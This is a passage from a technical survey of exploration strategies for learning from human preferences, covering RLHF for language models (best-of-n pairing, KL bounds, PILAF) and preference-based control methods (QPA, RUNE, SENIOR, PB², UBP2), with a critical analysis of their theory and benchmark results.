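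In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, they did use an exploring enhancer, but they approximated it with best-of-8 sampling.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

Everything so far assumes that a reward function explains the judges' choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No reward function can fit this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. Cycles are especially likely when a dataset pools choices from groups with different tastes.

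Ye and colleagues extended the algorithm to such cases. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that the first is preferred. The goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after a KL penalty on both. This is called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, if the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, so does the equilibrium policy.

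The main agent is now the equilibrium policy under the current preference model P̂. To choose the enhancer, Ye and colleagues generalise the ratio of out-of-sample to in-sample error. For each alternative preference model P, they divide the difference between P and P̂ on the new pair of policies by their difference on the pairs already judged. They call the largest of these ratios the information ratio and use it to measure the new pair's uncertainty. If a linear reward explains the choices, the information ratio is at most (1 + eᴮ) times the covariance-based norm.

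The guarantee has a similar form. The number of rounds depends on how often new pairs of policies can have a high information ratio after the learner has fitted the earlier ones, and the size of each batch grows like 1/ε². In their main version, Ye and colleagues let the enhancer maximise uncertainty over all policies, with no KL limit. They offer the limit as a refinement, because an unrestricted enhancer has no guarantee of its own and searching every policy may be impractical. The restricted set now has to contain the main agent's strongest opponent instead of the optimal policy, because the main agent's shortfall in this game depends on how much that opponent can win.

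They also found a practical benefit in reading both responses together. A preference model picked the better response in 94.8% of test questions on reasoning, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. The preference model was slightly worse on ordinary chat. Its advantage on reasoning is probably not evidence of cycles in preferences, because the better answer to a maths or coding question is rarely a matter of taste.

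### Why neural networks have no formula for uncertainty

The covariance-based norm is easy to compute because the reward is linear in the weights. One matrix summarises all the past comparisons, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the worst case without a search. A neural network's predictions are not linear in its weights, and training changes the features as well as the weights placed on them. To measure the uncertainty of a new comparison, a designer would have to find the network that agrees best with the current one on every judged pair while disagreeing most on the new pair. The information ratio expresses this problem in general terms but doesn't solve it. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, a practical guide to this kind of training, state that the uncertainty has no analytical form outside the linear case.

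Choosing an enhancer makes the problem even harder. The designer would need to know the uncertainty of every candidate policy, and each candidate is a language model whose average features can only be estimated from many samples. Even in the linear theory, the search maximises a convex function, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can stop at a local maximum of uncertainty.

One shortcut is to freeze a trained reward model and treat the outputs of its last hidden layer as the known features, which makes V easy to compute. But the network learned those features from the labelled data, so they may not capture what is new about a response unlike any in that data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists this type of norm among the estimates researchers have tried, along with Bayesian models and networks trained to represent their own epistemic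 uncertainty.

In their language-model experiments, Xiong and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues did not solve the constrained problem. When they wanted exploration, they used methods that needed less computation, such as best-of-n sampling and changes of sampling temperature, to get responses that differed from the main agent's, but not too much. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) makes the same compromise for problems that take several turns to solve. Its theoretical algorithm uses the exploration policy that maximises uncertainty, while its practical algorithm uses heuristics to select the policy.

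Some later theoretical work does not search for a second policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) both sample one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. Exploration comes from an optimistic reward estimate, which steers the current policy towards uncertain responses.

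## Replacing the uncertainty search with best and worst samples

Dong and colleagues wrote *RLHF Workflow* as a recipe that groups without a large company's budget could reproduce. It starts from the two-policy algorithm of Xiong and colleagues but drops the search for the most uncertain enhancer. Instead, the current model writes eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the preference pair.

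Neural networks give no formula for uncertainty, so Dong and colleagues keep only what they call the main insight of the exact problem, which is to make the two policies as different as possible while keeping the KL divergence between them moderate. Making two policies differ is much easier than finding a pair whose comparison is uncertain, but the two can differ greatly in ways that judges have already compared many times.

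### Cheap ways to get a second policy

A second policy can come from the same training run. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic's early Claude project compared models saved at different training steps, such as the ends of the first and second passes through the data. This requires almost no extra work, since training produces both models anyway. The two models differ only by the extra training, so comparing them mostly tests whether that training was an improvement.

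Llama 2's developers also varied the sampling temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a temperature T raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 96% and 4%, and a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 81% and 19%. The change applies to every token, whether or not the judges have seen that kind of response, so a temperature high enough to make rare ideas common also makes mistakes common.

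With best-of-n sampling, the enhancer is the main agent plus a reward model that filters its responses, so it needs no training of its own.

Dong and colleagues went further and filtered both sides, pairing the best and worst of eight responses sampled at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7. They discard a pair if the two responses are identical, because a comparison of a response with itself has no uncertainty. This pairing has since become a common default. *BEACON* (2025), which studies when to stop drawing samples, uses the best and worst of 16 as its baseline for iterative DPO. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, a group that includes Xiong and two co-authors of the original algorithm, also pair the best response with the worst when training on maths problems.

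### Why best-of-n stays close to the main agent

No one has to impose a KL limit on best-of-n sampling, because the number of samples already sets one. To see why, rank every response the main agent could write to a prompt by its score, and let u be a response's position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

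KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n when u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 8, the result is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every individual response is improbable, but loose when the same response comes up often. For example, if a model gives two possible answers equally often, best-of-8 returns the better one 255 times in 256, at a KL divergence of 0.67 nats. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula's value grows without limit.

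The original constraint required η times the KL divergence to be no more than the enhancer's uncertainty. With η = 0.1, which Dong and colleagues used, this product is at most 0.12 units of reward for best-of-8, so best-of-8 meets the constraint wherever the uncertainty is at least 0.12, though nobody checks that it is. The exact method also tightens its KL limit as the judges' answers accumulate, whereas the limit for best-of-8 stays at 1.20 nats.

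This argument is weaker when the best response is paired with the worst. Each of the two filtered policies is within 1.20 nats of the model that wrote the responses, but they are much further from each other. By the same kind of calculation, the KL divergence from worst-of-n to best-of-n is up to (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 nats for n = 8. Dong and colleagues say that their pairing keeps the theoretical guarantee because it chooses both policies to maximise the uncertainty between them, but that would require ranking responses by uncertainty, and they rank them by reward.

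### What a ranking by reward misses

The difference matters even in the two-feature example from the previous section. Judges had compared 99 pairs that differed in having a bulleted list and none that differed in having a joke. Suppose the fitted reward is 2 for a list and 0 for a joke.

Two responses that differ only in the list have a predicted gap of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so the true gap is plausibly between 1.9 and 2.1, and the judge will pick the response with the list 87% to 89% of the time. Two responses that differ only in the joke have a predicted gap of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so the judge might pick the response with the joke 27% to 73% of the time. A search for uncertainty would select the joke for the next query, while a ranking by reward would select the list yet again.

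Ranking by reward can still expose an odd response that the reward model overrates, because that response will tend to come first among the eight, where a judge will see it. Reddy and colleagues' reward-maximising queries worked this way. An underrated response may be exposed by coming last. Exposing either error requires a judge who is independent of the ranking. In Dong and colleagues' system, the same reward model ranks the responses and labels the pair, so its scores determine the label before the pair is chosen. Training on the pair can move the policy toward what the reward model prefers, but it can't correct the reward model.

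Best-of-n also can't return a response that the main agent never writes, as Beirami and colleagues' formula for the exact probability of each response shows. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so best-of-8 makes a rare response at most eight times as likely. If the main agent joked once in a million answers, best-of-8 would joke at most eight times in a million. The exact constraint would have allowed an enhancer that joked in nearly 6% of its answers.

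Repeated rounds can move the policy further than a single round because each starts from a newly trained model. Anthropic's early runs ended with a KL divergence of more than 25 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-n would need at least 200 billion samples per prompt to get that far in one round. However, training only builds on what earlier rounds sampled.

### The 8B system and the Zephyr run

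Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on public instruction data, then ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, they collected new pairs, added them to the old ones and trained on the combined set with DPO for two passes. They kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy but continued training from the previous round's model, which halved the training time without an apparent loss of quality.

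They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets and used it as the judge. A pairwise preference model scores only pairs of responses, so using one to rank eight responses would have taken many more evaluations.

The final text of *RLHF Workflow* gives the number of generated responses as 20,000 × 16 per round, but the 16 should almost certainly be 8. The procedure uses n = 8, its policies are named best-of-8 and worst-of-8, and another version of the text gives 20,000 × 8. With n = 16, the KL bound would be 1.84 nats instead of 1.20.

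Dong and colleagues evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own. The length-controlled score adjusts for GPT-4's bias toward longer responses.

| Training method | Judge during training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline DPO | Labels in an existing dataset | 22.5% |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of 8 | Their own reward model | 31.3% |
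| The same, with a penalty on length | Their own reward model | 38.1% |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of 8 | UltraRM-13B | 20.7% |

The large jump from 22.5% to 31.3% can't be credited to exploration, because the two runs differed in several other ways. The offline run trained for one pass on Nectar, a preference dataset. The iterative run used different prompts, responses from its own model, a different judge and more training, as well as a rule for picking pairs. Separating the effect of exploration from that of fresh data would require a third run that paired two random responses from the current model and used the same judge as the iterative run.

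The other rows suggest how much the judge matters. When UltraRM-13B replaced Dong and colleagues' own reward model, the iterative method scored slightly below offline DPO, although it still chose the best and worst of eight responses. They found that UltraRM-13B favours long responses more strongly and is worse at judging reasoning. The length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, had almost as large an effect as moving from offline to iterative training. It also cut the average response length by 42%. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark that doesn't correct for length, the penalty lowered the score from 29.1 to 22.1, so part of the improvement depends on how one treats length.

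Xiong and colleagues had run a smaller version of this recipe a few months earlier. They started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT conversations, and used UltraFeedback prompts with UltraRM-13B as the judge. They explored with best-of-8 sampling for three rounds. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose each round, passed the offline baseline in the second round and reached 24.17% in the third. The raw score was 30.49%, and they attribute the difference to the judge's bias toward length. The 34.79% in their introduction comes from another run with a stronger reward model, filtered prompts and additional prompts written by GPT-4.

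The Zephyr comparison is somewhat better controlled, because the offline baseline also trained on UltraFeedback. But the baseline's responses came from other models and its labels from GPT-4, so the comparison still can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of exploration. Iterative DPO also beat a second baseline, RAFT, which repeatedly trains on the best of n responses from the current model and so has fresh data and the same kind of filter. The remaining difference is that DPO also learns from the rejected response, so this result supports learning from comparisons rather than any particular way of exploring.

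### Is a wider gap always better?

Widening the gap in reward between paired responses does not reliably improve performance, which suggests that a large gap is not a good substitute for uncertainty. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) widened the gap by raising the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and always pairing the best with the worst. Across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, performance fluctuated or eventually fell, with the clearest decline in the chat version of Llama 3.

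Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings and found that the rejected response should be about two standard deviations below the mean, not the worst one. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was two below, Llama 3 scored 48.2%, about 3 points more than with the usual best-and-worst method. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, it scored only 34.6%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they read as a sign of overfitting.

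This result does not count against using the worst of eight samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of eight averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the worst of 200. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also found that pairs with the largest gaps trained better models than random pairs or pairs with the smallest gaps. So moderately wide gaps do seem to help DPO. But in both cases, an automatic scorer had already rated every candidate, and the remaining choice was which pairs to train on. When a person has to supply the preference, asking about a pair with an obvious winner may provide little new information.

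### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, considered this case, in which the judge only compares two responses and can't score eight candidates beforehand. PILAF stands for policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback. It gets its two responses from tilted versions of the current policy π. The tilts use DPO's implied reward, η · log(π/π₀):

π₊ ∝ π · (π/π₀)^η

π₋ ∝ π · (π₀/π)^η

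π₊ goes further in the direction that training has taken so far, and π₋ goes part of the way back. Suppose a response is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy. With η = 0.1, its weight rises by 26% in π₊ and falls by 21% in π₋, before rescaling. For each prompt, a weighted coin decides whether to draw one response from each tilted policy or both from π.

The reason for this mixture lies in the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. DPO fits the probability that one response wins, but the training objective depends on the rewards themselves. When two responses are equally good, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap shifts the predicted probability by 2.5 percentage points. When the gap is 2, the same error shifts it by only 1 point, so DPO reacts less strongly to it. The theoretical version of PILAF compensates by changing how often each pair appears. Together with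 a weight on each prompt, it multiplies the presence of a pair with an implied gap of Δ by a number proportional to

2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)

which is exactly the reciprocal of the curve's slope. A pair with a gap of 2 thus gets 2.4 times the boost of an evenly matched pair.

Feng and colleagues call the scheme optimal because of two results. First, under this scheme the DPO update points in the direction that most increases the true objective, apart from a second-order error. Second, with many comparisons, the policy's shortfall shrinks like d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons, for any true reward function that the model can represent exactly. The second result requires many more comparisons than parameters, which a model with 8 billion parameters will never have. Neither theorem proves that other ways of sampling must do worse.

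A more general lemma in the same paper gives the value of a comparison as p(1 − p) multiplied by a measure of how differently the two responses bear on the model's parameters, where p is the probability that one response wins. The ideal pair is therefore evenly matched in quality, but its responses bear on the parameters very differently. A best-and-worst pair with a reward gap of 5 has a p(1 − p) about 38 times smaller than an even pair, so its responses would have to differ much more in how they bear on the parameters for the comparison to be worth as much. But PILAF keeps no record of what people have already compared. After a thousand answers about lists, it would still choose queries about lists and jokes at the same rates, so it does not restore the epistemic uncertainty that the exact problem maximises.

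### PILAF in practice

The theoretical coin depends on sums over every possible response, which no one can compute for a language model. Feng and colleagues replace those sums with 1, which makes the coin fair and the prompt weights equal. They argue that this approximation is accurate when η is small. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the exact coin gives the tilted pair a probability of at least one half, so the approximation is biased toward using that pair too rarely for prompts where the implied reward varies widely.

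They also apply the tilt one token at a time. If h and h₀ are the scores that the current and reference models give to each possible next token, π₊ uses (1 + η)h − ηh₀ and π₋ uses (1 − η)h + ηh₀. Generating a pair takes three passes through a model on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling and eight for best-of-8. The judge evaluates only two responses, while Dong and colleagues' method needs scores for all eight.

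The tilts explore only along the line between the reference policy and the current one. In the first round, those are the same model, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. Later, π₋ can bring back some behaviour suppressed by training. A response that the reference policy gives once in 100 answers and the current policy gives once in a million becomes about 2.5 times as likely under π₋, before rescaling. PILAF won't produce a response that neither model gives.

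Feng and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A reward model of the same size served as the simulated judge. In the iterative setting, they collected a full batch of answers before training on it, while in the online setting they collected new answers at every training step. All methods started from the same model and got one comparison per pair. For best-of-8, they used DPO's implied reward to pick the best and worst of eight answers and had the judge compare only those two.

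| Source of the pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policies | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
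| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. The published objective for the current and reference policies in the online setting is −8.96, which does not match the reward and KL divergence listed beside it. That method also used a modified loss, so its results don't depend only on the choice of responses.

Unlike the 8B system and the Zephyr run, this experiment includes a comparison with passive exploration using fresh labels (the first row). Best-of-8 and PILAF both beat this baseline on the objective in both settings. In the iterative setting, PILAF also reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a saving of about 40% in labels and computation. When they started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset, PILAF again finished with a higher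 reward and a lower KL divergence than passive exploration.

Most of the advantage, however, comes from staying closer to the reference policy. In the online setting, PILAF improves the objective by 0.69 over passive exploration, but the reward accounts for only 0.08 of that. Best-of-8 earned less reward than passive exploration there, but scored higher on the objective because its KL divergence was much lower. A lower KL divergence is a real gain under this objective, but it is weak evidence that either method found better kinds of response. The simulated judge was also built to follow the Bradley–Terry model, as PILAF's theory assumes. Feng and colleagues leave tests with human judges and larger models to future work.

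## Keeping queries close to the current policy in control tasks

PILAF and best-of-n sampling show the judge responses that the current model has just written. Many control systems instead show clips from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the policy keeps training on so that it needs less time in the environment. Some of those clips come from earlier in training, when the policy behaved quite differently. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that asking about these older clips wastes much of the judge's effort. The clips are out of distribution for the current policy, and the judge's answers mostly correct rewards for situations the policy rarely encounters. They propose asking only about recent behaviour, which seems to conflict with the search for unfamiliar queries in the previous sections.

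### Eight questions about a moving point

Hu and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a point that has to cross a square from one corner to the other, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. A program with access to the distance to the goal judges a total of eight queries, each comparing two five-step clips. The learner is PEBBLE, which trains on a replay buffer.

The first query was random in every run. After that, one version of PEBBLE picked clips at random from its stored experience, another picked the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and a third picked recently recorded clips. The random and disagreement-based versions mostly chose clips from places outside the current policy's usual path. The version that used recent clips learned faster.

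A reward model can become more accurate overall without improving the policy, because the policy trains only on rewards from the states it visits. Suppose the policy visits 5% of all states and the reward model's error is 1 everywhere. Answers that remove the error from half of the states, all outside that 5%, cut the average error by 50% but leave the policy's training signal as bad as before. Removing the error from the visited states instead would cut the average by only 5%, but it would correct every reward the policy currently receives. Disagreement among reward models tends to be largest where labels are scarce, so a rule that selects queries by disagreement can easily use them up on states the policy doesn't visit.

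Hu and colleagues found the same mismatch in three simulated walking and running tasks. They calculated how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each queried clip. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher when PEBBLE could choose only from recent clips. This restriction alone also raised PEBBLE's scores considerably. It is their cleanest evidence, because their full method changes several things at once.

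### A short buffer with two uses

The full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), keeps a second, much smaller buffer of only the latest trajectories, usually 10, compared with 100 in PEBBLE's pool of possible queries. At each feedback session, QPA draws pairs of clips at random from the small buffer and sends them to the judge. It uses one reward model and no acquisition function. After refitting the reward model, it recalculates the rewards for everything in the large replay buffer.

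QPA also uses the small buffer to train the value function, which predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The policy improves by shifting towards actions with high predicted value, so accurate rewards on its current path help little if the value function rarely trains on that path. QPA therefore draws half of each training batch from the small buffer and half from the large one, a method Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. Drawing 80% from the small buffer worked about as well, but drawing none from it worked worse. Once the query budget runs out, QPA returns to sampling from the large buffer alone.

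QPA also gets more training data from each answer by cutting 20 pairs of shorter snippets from every labelled pair and giving each the original pair's label. PEBBLE does not do this, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of recent queries.

### What the error bound assumes

An appendix gives a bound on the error of the value function. Let d be the distribution of states and actions that the current policy visits. Suppose that, on average over d, the learned reward is within ε of the true reward, and the trained value function is within α of the exact value function for the learned reward. Then its average distance from the true value function is at most

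ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to 1 to the value error. Recent queries are meant to reduce ε, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce α.

The bound assumes both conditions and does not show that recent queries achieve the first. It also covers only how well the learner evaluates its current policy. To improve, the learner must compare the actions it takes now with actions it rarely takes, and its errors in valuing the rarely taken actions could be large without affecting the bound. The proof also assumes that the distribution of states one step later is identical to d, which is true for a policy in a steady state but not in general when episodes keep restarting from the same place. Hu and colleagues present the bound as intuition for the method and do not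 claim that it is tight.

### Results with fixed budgets

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and three robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. A program with access to the true reward answered the queries. SURF, the stronger of the two main baselines on several tasks, adds its own labels to unlabelled pairs when its reward model is confident. The last column gives the results of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

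| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
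| Open drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Open door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference learners on every task. The saving in queries is clearest for the walker, where QPA scored 672 with 60 queries and PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence, because QPA leads PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points while the standard deviation across five runs is about 40 points in most cases. Recent queries also can't make up for a budget that is far too small. With 5,000 queries instead of 10,000, QPA scored only 79 on the humanoid task.

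Two people supplied 100 preferences for the cheetah task, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The resulting gait looked more natural than the one learned from the program's rankings. The program scored only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah sliding forward on its back above one standing still.

### Exploring states without exploring queries

Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries in the locomotion tasks from the whole replay buffer and the rest from the recent one, but performance fell. They conclude that looking for high-reward behaviour in the large buffer wastes feedback, because random draws from it include such behaviour only by chance.

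The test is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because the large buffer contains only what the same learner has already done, mostly under earlier, worse policies. The experiment did not include new behaviour generated because a judgement about it would be useful, such as ReQueST's synthetic clips or the enhancer's responses.

QPA still relies on the policy for new behaviour. Its training algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for varying its actions as well as for earning predicted reward. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for variety, performance got worse. This is passive exploration, because the policy explores new states and the judge sees only a sample of what it has recently found there.

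The size of the small buffer requires a similar balance. With 50 trajectories instead of 10, QPA lost its advantage in quadruped running. With five, QPA did not always improve, possibly because clips from so few trajectories are too similar.

Two recent clips can still make a poor query if they come from different stages of a task, such as reaching a handle and then pulling it. *STAIR* (2025) found that people tend to prefer whichever clip starts later in the task, so their answers mostly reflect which stage is closer to the end and give little guidance on what to do in the current stage. *STAIR* therefore pairs clips from the same stage.

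### Rewarding the agent for uncertain or neglected states

An earlier line of work left the choice of clips alone and changed what the agent records. RUNE (reward uncertainty for exploration) comes from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It trains three reward models on the same answers and gives the agent

average predicted reward + β · (standard deviation of the three predictions)

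at each step. The second term is an exploration bonus, because it draws the agent towards states where the reward models disagree. β starts at 0.05 and decays during training. Each prediction lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus can never be much more than 0.05 per step, which mainly matters when the predicted rewards are nearly equal.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on MetaWorld tasks with a simulated judge. Success rose from 80% to 100% at closing a door with 500 queries, and at sweeping an object into a hole with 10,000. Both baselines had a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs, consistent with four perfect runs and one complete failure, so a single run succeeding instead of failing could account for each gain. However, RUNE matched or beat the baseline in every reported comparison, including those with a learner that has no replay buffer.

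Liang and colleagues also found that RUNE's reward models were closer to the true reward on states visited by random policies. By Hu and colleagues' argument, this accuracy need not help the policy, because a trained agent may never visit those states.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, changed both the clips and the exploration. To choose queries, SENIOR samples pairs from the whole replay buffer and keeps those in which the robot's gripper moves a lot. From these, it chooses pairs in which the two main directions of movement differ most, on the theory that people find such clips easier to compare. (The published formula takes the dot product of the two directions and prefers low values. But the method used to find each direction doesn't determine its sign, so two parallel movements could score −1 and count as opposites unless the code corrects for this.)

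SENIOR gives a high exploration bonus to gripper positions that appear often in the labelled clips but that the agent has seldom visited. Ni and colleagues treat frequent appearance in the clips as a sign of human interest. SENIOR sends the agent towards positions the judge has already seen, whereas RUNE sends it where the reward is still uncertain given the answers so far. In one door-locking run, SENIOR's agent concentrated on the area around the lock, while RUNE's did not.

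With budgets of 250 or 1,000 queries, SENIOR added to PEBBLE had an average success rate of 86% over six MetaWorld tasks. RUNE averaged 60%, and QPA and plain PEBBLE both averaged 53%. Adding SENIOR to a stronger learner raised that learner's average from 54% to 97%. QPA's results ranged from 90% at locking a door to 26% at closing a window. At unlocking a door, QPA scored 28% and PEBBLE 52%, so the small lead QPA had on that task in Hu and colleagues' experiments did not hold with a smaller budget and a different set-up.

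These results don't establish why SENIOR works. The selection rule was meant to make comparisons easy, but the judge was a program for which no pair is hard to compare, so the experiments could not show that benefit directly. The selection rule and the bonus each helped when used alone. On a real robot arm, the best SENIOR policy opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the best competitor, but the preferences used to train those policies were also simulated.

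*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach between these methods and QPA. It explores to extend the labelled data, but concentrates on regions near the current policy.

### Three policies instead of one

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) keeps QPA's focus on recent behaviour but takes that behaviour from three policies. One, the anchor, maximises the learned reward. The other two receive an additional bonus for being recognisable. A classifier predicts which of the three policies produced a given state, and a policy receives more reward in states where the classifier identifies it correctly. The judge then compares clips from different policies.

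A policy receives this bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's. This rule makes sense only for positive returns, since 90% of a negative return is higher than the return itself. PB² therefore limits how much predicted reward an exploring policy may give up, whereas the two-policy algorithm for language models limited the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent. After each feedback session, PB² copies the anchor's networks to the other two policies and switches the bonus off for about 5,000 steps, so that all three first adjust to the new reward model.

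The most direct test of QPA against wider search uses two tasks and between 4 and 20 queries. The first task is a navigation problem much like the one Hu and colleagues used. Its score is a sum of negative distances, so values closer to zero are better. The second is a maze, where higher scores are better. All scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Queries | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
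| Navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| Navigation | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| Navigation | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| Navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

PB² beats QPA in six of the eight comparisons. It loses with 10 queries in the open square, and it has the lowest score of all with 8 queries in the maze. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. PB²'s leads over QPA with 4 queries in the square and 20 in the maze are the most convincing. Its navigation score got worse between 6 and 8 queries.

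The table also weakens Hu and colleagues' motivating example. On a nearly identical task with the same eight queries, QPA did worse on average than PEBBLE, which chooses from older clips, although the runs varied too much to show which method is better. Driss and colleagues used 50-step clips, whereas Hu and colleagues used five-step ones, so the advantage of recent clips may depend on details such as clip length.

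With a perfect judge, PB² and QPA performed about equally on DMControl locomotion tasks with larger budgets. Driss and colleagues then made the judge answer at random whenever two clips had returns within 10% of each other. With this judge, PB² scored about 750 on the walking task, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. Clips from distinct policies are easier to tell apart than clips from one policy, which often have returns close enough to trigger the random answers.

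Training three policies did not help by itself. Driss and colleagues ran a version without the bonus, in which each policy followed its own reward model from an ensemble. The reward models were so similar that the policies were too, and this version performed much like QPA.

### Planning towards uncertainty

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from QPA. UBP2 (uncertainty-balanced preference planning) learns a dynamics model along with the reward, and uses that model to predict the next 7 or 11 steps under many possible action sequences. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and long-term value, plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value. It takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence in the real environment, then plans again. Unlike Liu and colleagues' planner, UBP2 starts without a trained dynamics model. It stops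 planning this way when the query budget runs out.

UBP2 draws its queries from the whole replay buffer. For each pair, every reward model in the ensemble predicts the probability that the first clip wins, and UBP2 ranks the pairs by the average of those predictions plus their standard deviation. The printed formula doesn't match Nabail and colleagues' description of it as favouring clips with high and uncertain rewards, and it can prefer a comparison whose answer is nearly certain. For example, a pair scores 0.99 if every model gives the first clip a 99% chance of winning, while an evenly matched pair with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a lot of disagreement, scores only 0.8.

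Across ten MetaWorld tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 queries, success averaged over training was 76.1% for UBP2 and 60.8% for RUNE. UBP2 without either the uncertainty bonuses or the selection rule reached 62.6%. Planning with a dynamics model therefore added less than two points, and nearly all of the lead over RUNE comes from the bonuses and the rule. Removing the selection rule alone lowered success by 6.8 points, more than removing any other single part. The rule clearly helps in these tasks, though the formula makes it doubtful that the benefit comes from asking about uncertain pairs.

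Nabail and colleagues did not compare UBP2 with QPA, so their results don't show whether recent clips would have worked better with the same planner. The researchers prove that UBP2's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, provided that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, the planner finds the best plan and the errors in the value function stay limited. The proof models the reward and dynamics as Gaussian processes, while the real system uses ensembles of neural networks. The proof also leaves out the error from learning rewards through comparisons.

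### When a recent buffer becomes a trap

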